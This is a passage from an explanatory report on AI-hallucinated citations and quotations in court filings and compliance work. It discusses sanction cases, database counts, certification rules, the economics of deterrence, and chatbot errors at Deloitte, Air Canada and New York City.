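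A general review of the cited cases isn't enough to catch false quotations. Jason Greaves, a lawyer in the litigation over the Trump administration's mass layoffs, had Claude draft a motion because he was short of time. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*, he sent the draft to a colleague for fact-checking and reviewed the cited cases "generally" to confirm that they applied. Both checks missed false quotations that exact string matching would have flagged.

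Misrepresentations are also harder to correct. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a November 2026 Delaware decision in which a lawyer had removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. In Oregon, Brigandi similarly deleted the nonexistent cases but kept the claims they had supported.

### Why the counts give no error rate

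The database is growing quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. According to Vaquill, it listed 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States.

Those figures work out at about five new entries a day in both halves of the period, so the overall pace in 2026 was high but no longer increasing. Entries for US lawyers were still rising, with 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from about the first nine months of 2026. Some of the growth may come from better searching, since Charlotin also adds older decisions that readers send in.

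Charlotin includes a decision only if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He doesn't try to cover all false citations or all use of AI in court.

An entry therefore doesn't always mean that a lawyer was sanctioned. In the January list, 20 of the 50 decisions ended in nothing more than a warning. Of the US entries, 885 involve people without a lawyer and 587 involve lawyers. Only 116 of those 587 record a professional sanction, and 158 record a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000. Some entries may record both.

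These counts can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. In a given year, 500 detected cases would be 0.5% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings but 0.05% of a million. The counts are also incomplete, because an error enters the database only if somebody notices it, the judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision.

The same gap affects comparisons between groups. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, analysed 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers were overwhelmingly from solo practices and small firms. Lawyers in small firms may make more of these errors because they have fewer people to check their work. But they also make up a large part of the profession, and big firms may be better at catching an error or settling the matter before a judge writes an opinion.

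The database is also a poor basis for comparing products. Most entries for US lawyers don't identify the tool. Of the 117 that do, about 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 name Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT has far more users than most of the others, so it would probably appear most often even if it made fewer errors per document. The figures do show that buying a specialist legal product doesn't remove the risk.

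### What raises or lowers a penalty

Judges seem to care most about what a lawyer does after someone questions a citation. In *Mata*, Judge Castel based the fine on bad faith, citing the lawyers' "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. In Colorado, Zachariah Crabill blamed a legal intern for false citations that had come from ChatGPT. The disciplinary judge approved a suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days to be served if Crabill completed two years' probation.

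The Sixth Circuit gave four reasons for treating the *Whiting* lawyers harshly:

- They submitted the false citations while appealing penalties for earlier misconduct.
- Both had already faced discipline for dishonesty towards a court.
- They defied an order to explain what had happened.
- They accused the court of conspiring against them instead of apologising.

The number of errors also matters, and so does making more of them after a warning. In *Couvrette*, the opponents flagged the first two nonexistent cases in April 2025, and Brigandi cited six more about a month later.

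A quick and complete correction helps. The *Wadsworth* court credited the lawyer for being honest, withdrawing the filings and paying the other side's fees, but still fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. According to Law360's *Buchalter Won't Be Sanctioned For 'Hallucinated' AI Citations* (2025), an Oregon federal judge imposed no sanctions after accepting the remedial action that a large firm and its co-counsel had taken or promised.

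Oregon's Court of Appeals reduced a fine for similar reasons in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*. At the court's usual rates, the fine for at least 15 false citations and nine false quotations would have been at least $16,500, but the court imposed $10,000 because the lawyer had explained the errors in detail and introduced new procedures. His office already had a policy against using AI for research or drafting. According to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*, someone used AI to make an outline anyway. When staff found few supporting cases in the legal databases, they searched the web and copied citations from what looked like genuine legal analysis. A ban on chatbots wouldn't have covered that last step, since any web page can contain AI-written legal analysis.

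The source of an error can affect how much blame a lawyer gets. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a nonexistent case came from Bloomberg Law, an established research service. The judge called the error inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions. This offers people who use reputable tools some protection, but not much. In *Farris*, where the lawyer used Westlaw's CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with products from trusted suppliers.

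A compliance team can apply the same lessons to a report it has already sent out. It should check every other citation, tell the recipients what was wrong and how it happened, and correct the conclusions as well as the references. As *Mata* shows, the team can't verify a citation by asking the model that produced it whether it is real.

### Certification rules

Some courts now require a written statement that someone has checked the citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one southern state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The requirement applies regardless of how the lawyer found the source, which avoids disputes about what counts as AI.

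Other courts have decided against a general rule, including the Fifth Circuit, which considered requiring certificates about AI use but didn't adopt the proposal. The argument against such a rule is that a lawyer's signature already certifies a filing's contents, so a separate certificate adds paperwork for careful lawyers and may not change what careless ones do. Courts can also require certification as a penalty, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Lnu* when it ordered the firm to certify its AI use for two years.

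A certificate helps most if its wording requires a specific check. Certifying that "the authorities exist" requires the signer to check that none are fabricated. Certifying that they are "accurately cited" probably requires checking the name, number and quotation, but a lawyer could sign in good faith without checking whether the passage supports the argument. A company that writes its own sign-off form could also have the signer certify that they have read each cited clause, with its definitions and exceptions, and that the version was in force on the relevant date.

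### Whether sanctions deter

The Sixth Circuit chose $15,000 per lawyer partly because smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate", citing the continuing stream of cases. Some lawyers have repeated the error even after paying. *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (Kaste, 2026) mentions the $3,000 fines imposed in 2025 on lawyers for Mike Lindell, the head of MyPillow. According to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, the court sanctioned counsel in the same case again in May 2026 over a miscited decision, and doubted that human error alone explained it.

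The number of cases could keep rising even if each lawyer became more careful, because more lawyers use AI each year and judges and opponents have learned to look for its errors. Courts also issue sanctions well after the errors are filed. The Delaware sanctions of November 2026 concerned a brief from the previous year, before courts had imposed many of the largest penalties.

A small fixed fine may not change behaviour. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and checking a citation takes five minutes, each check costs $25. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of citations when working from memory. At that rate, Oregon's $500 fine makes the expected fine for an unchecked citation 0.0657 × $500, or about $33, if the court catches every invented one. Skipping the check is cheaper unless the chance of being caught is above about 76%. For a model that invents one citation in a hundred, the expected fine is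 at most $5, so it would never justify a $25 check.

The judge in *Couvrette* had a similar concern, writing that lawyers "weigh risks and rewards for a living" and might treat a known penalty as a cost of doing business. Adding the opponents' fees brought the total to about $7,350 for each nonexistent case. At that amount, a 5% chance of being caught makes checking worthwhile in the same example.

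Other consequences may matter more than the fines. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* describes a lawyer who asked for permission to appear in another state's court after the *Wadsworth* sanctions. The judge was "troubled" by his record and saw no sign that he had learned from it. Losing a case or a client can also do far more harm than a fine. In June 2026 the Oregon Supreme Court imposed its first AI-related sanctions, which included dismissing a petition, according to the State of Oregon's announcement.

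None of this measures deterrence directly. A proper test would compare similar courts with different penalties and check a random sample of filings from each, including those nobody had challenged.

### Three cases outside litigation

No opposing lawyer reviews a report or a chatbot answer, so an error may spread for months before anyone checks it. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which such errors embarrassed governments.

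In 2025 the Australian government published the consulting firm Deloitte's review of the computer system that helps enforce the obligations of people on unemployment benefits. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judgment in a case about Robodebt, an earlier government scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from benefit recipients. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system for part of the work.

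Deloitte agreed with the government department to repay the final instalment of its fee, and taxpayers bore the rest of the cost. No court ordered the refund. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, but a reader of the first version couldn't have known which statements had real support, and the department had paid for a well-supported review of whether a system followed the law.

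A tribunal in British Columbia ruled on liability in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's own policy page, which stated that the discount wasn't available after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

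The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving someone false information without reasonable care when they are entitled to rely on it. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Although the correct text was one click away, the tribunal held that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

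The decision doesn't establish what kind of software the chatbot used. It may not have been a large language model, since the conversation took place in November 2022, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the type of software. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, though its logic would apply to any company that uses a model to explain its terms to customers.

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, found that it gave wrong answers about the law. It had told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords that they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and shops that they could stop accepting cash. All three practices are generally illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings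 that answers could be wrong.

The risk here fell on the users. An employer who took workers' tips would have owed them the money, because a mistake about the law is rarely a defence, and the warnings would have made it harder to blame the city. Unlike Air Canada's customer, who had a contract with the company that gave the bad answer, a business owner who asks a public chatbot has no contract with the city and owes the legal duty to someone else. Compliance staff who consult a model about their own obligations are usually in the business owner's position.

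### Who is responsible for AI-assisted compliance work

Professional bodies have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, tells lawyers to review AI output carefully before using it in court, to avoid making false statements. Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow them. Under the opinion, the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. Oregon's state bar is more specific and requires lawyers to review any AI output that discusses the facts of a case or supplies a citation, quotation or conclusion.

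FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, similarly reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. A firm accused of poor supervision therefore can't defend itself by blaming the tool's supplier.

The ethics code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers from signing plans or documents that weren't prepared under their direction and control, or that deal with subjects outside their competence. An engineer who signs an AI-drafted assessment without reading the standard would have trouble complying with either rule.

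These rules determine who answers to the court, the client or the regulator. Whether that person or company can then recover money from the AI supplier depends largely on the contract. Suppliers commonly limit their liability and make the customer responsible for checking the output. A company that wants a supplier to share the cost of errors has to negotiate this before buying the product, and will need records of the text the system received, its output and who checked it.
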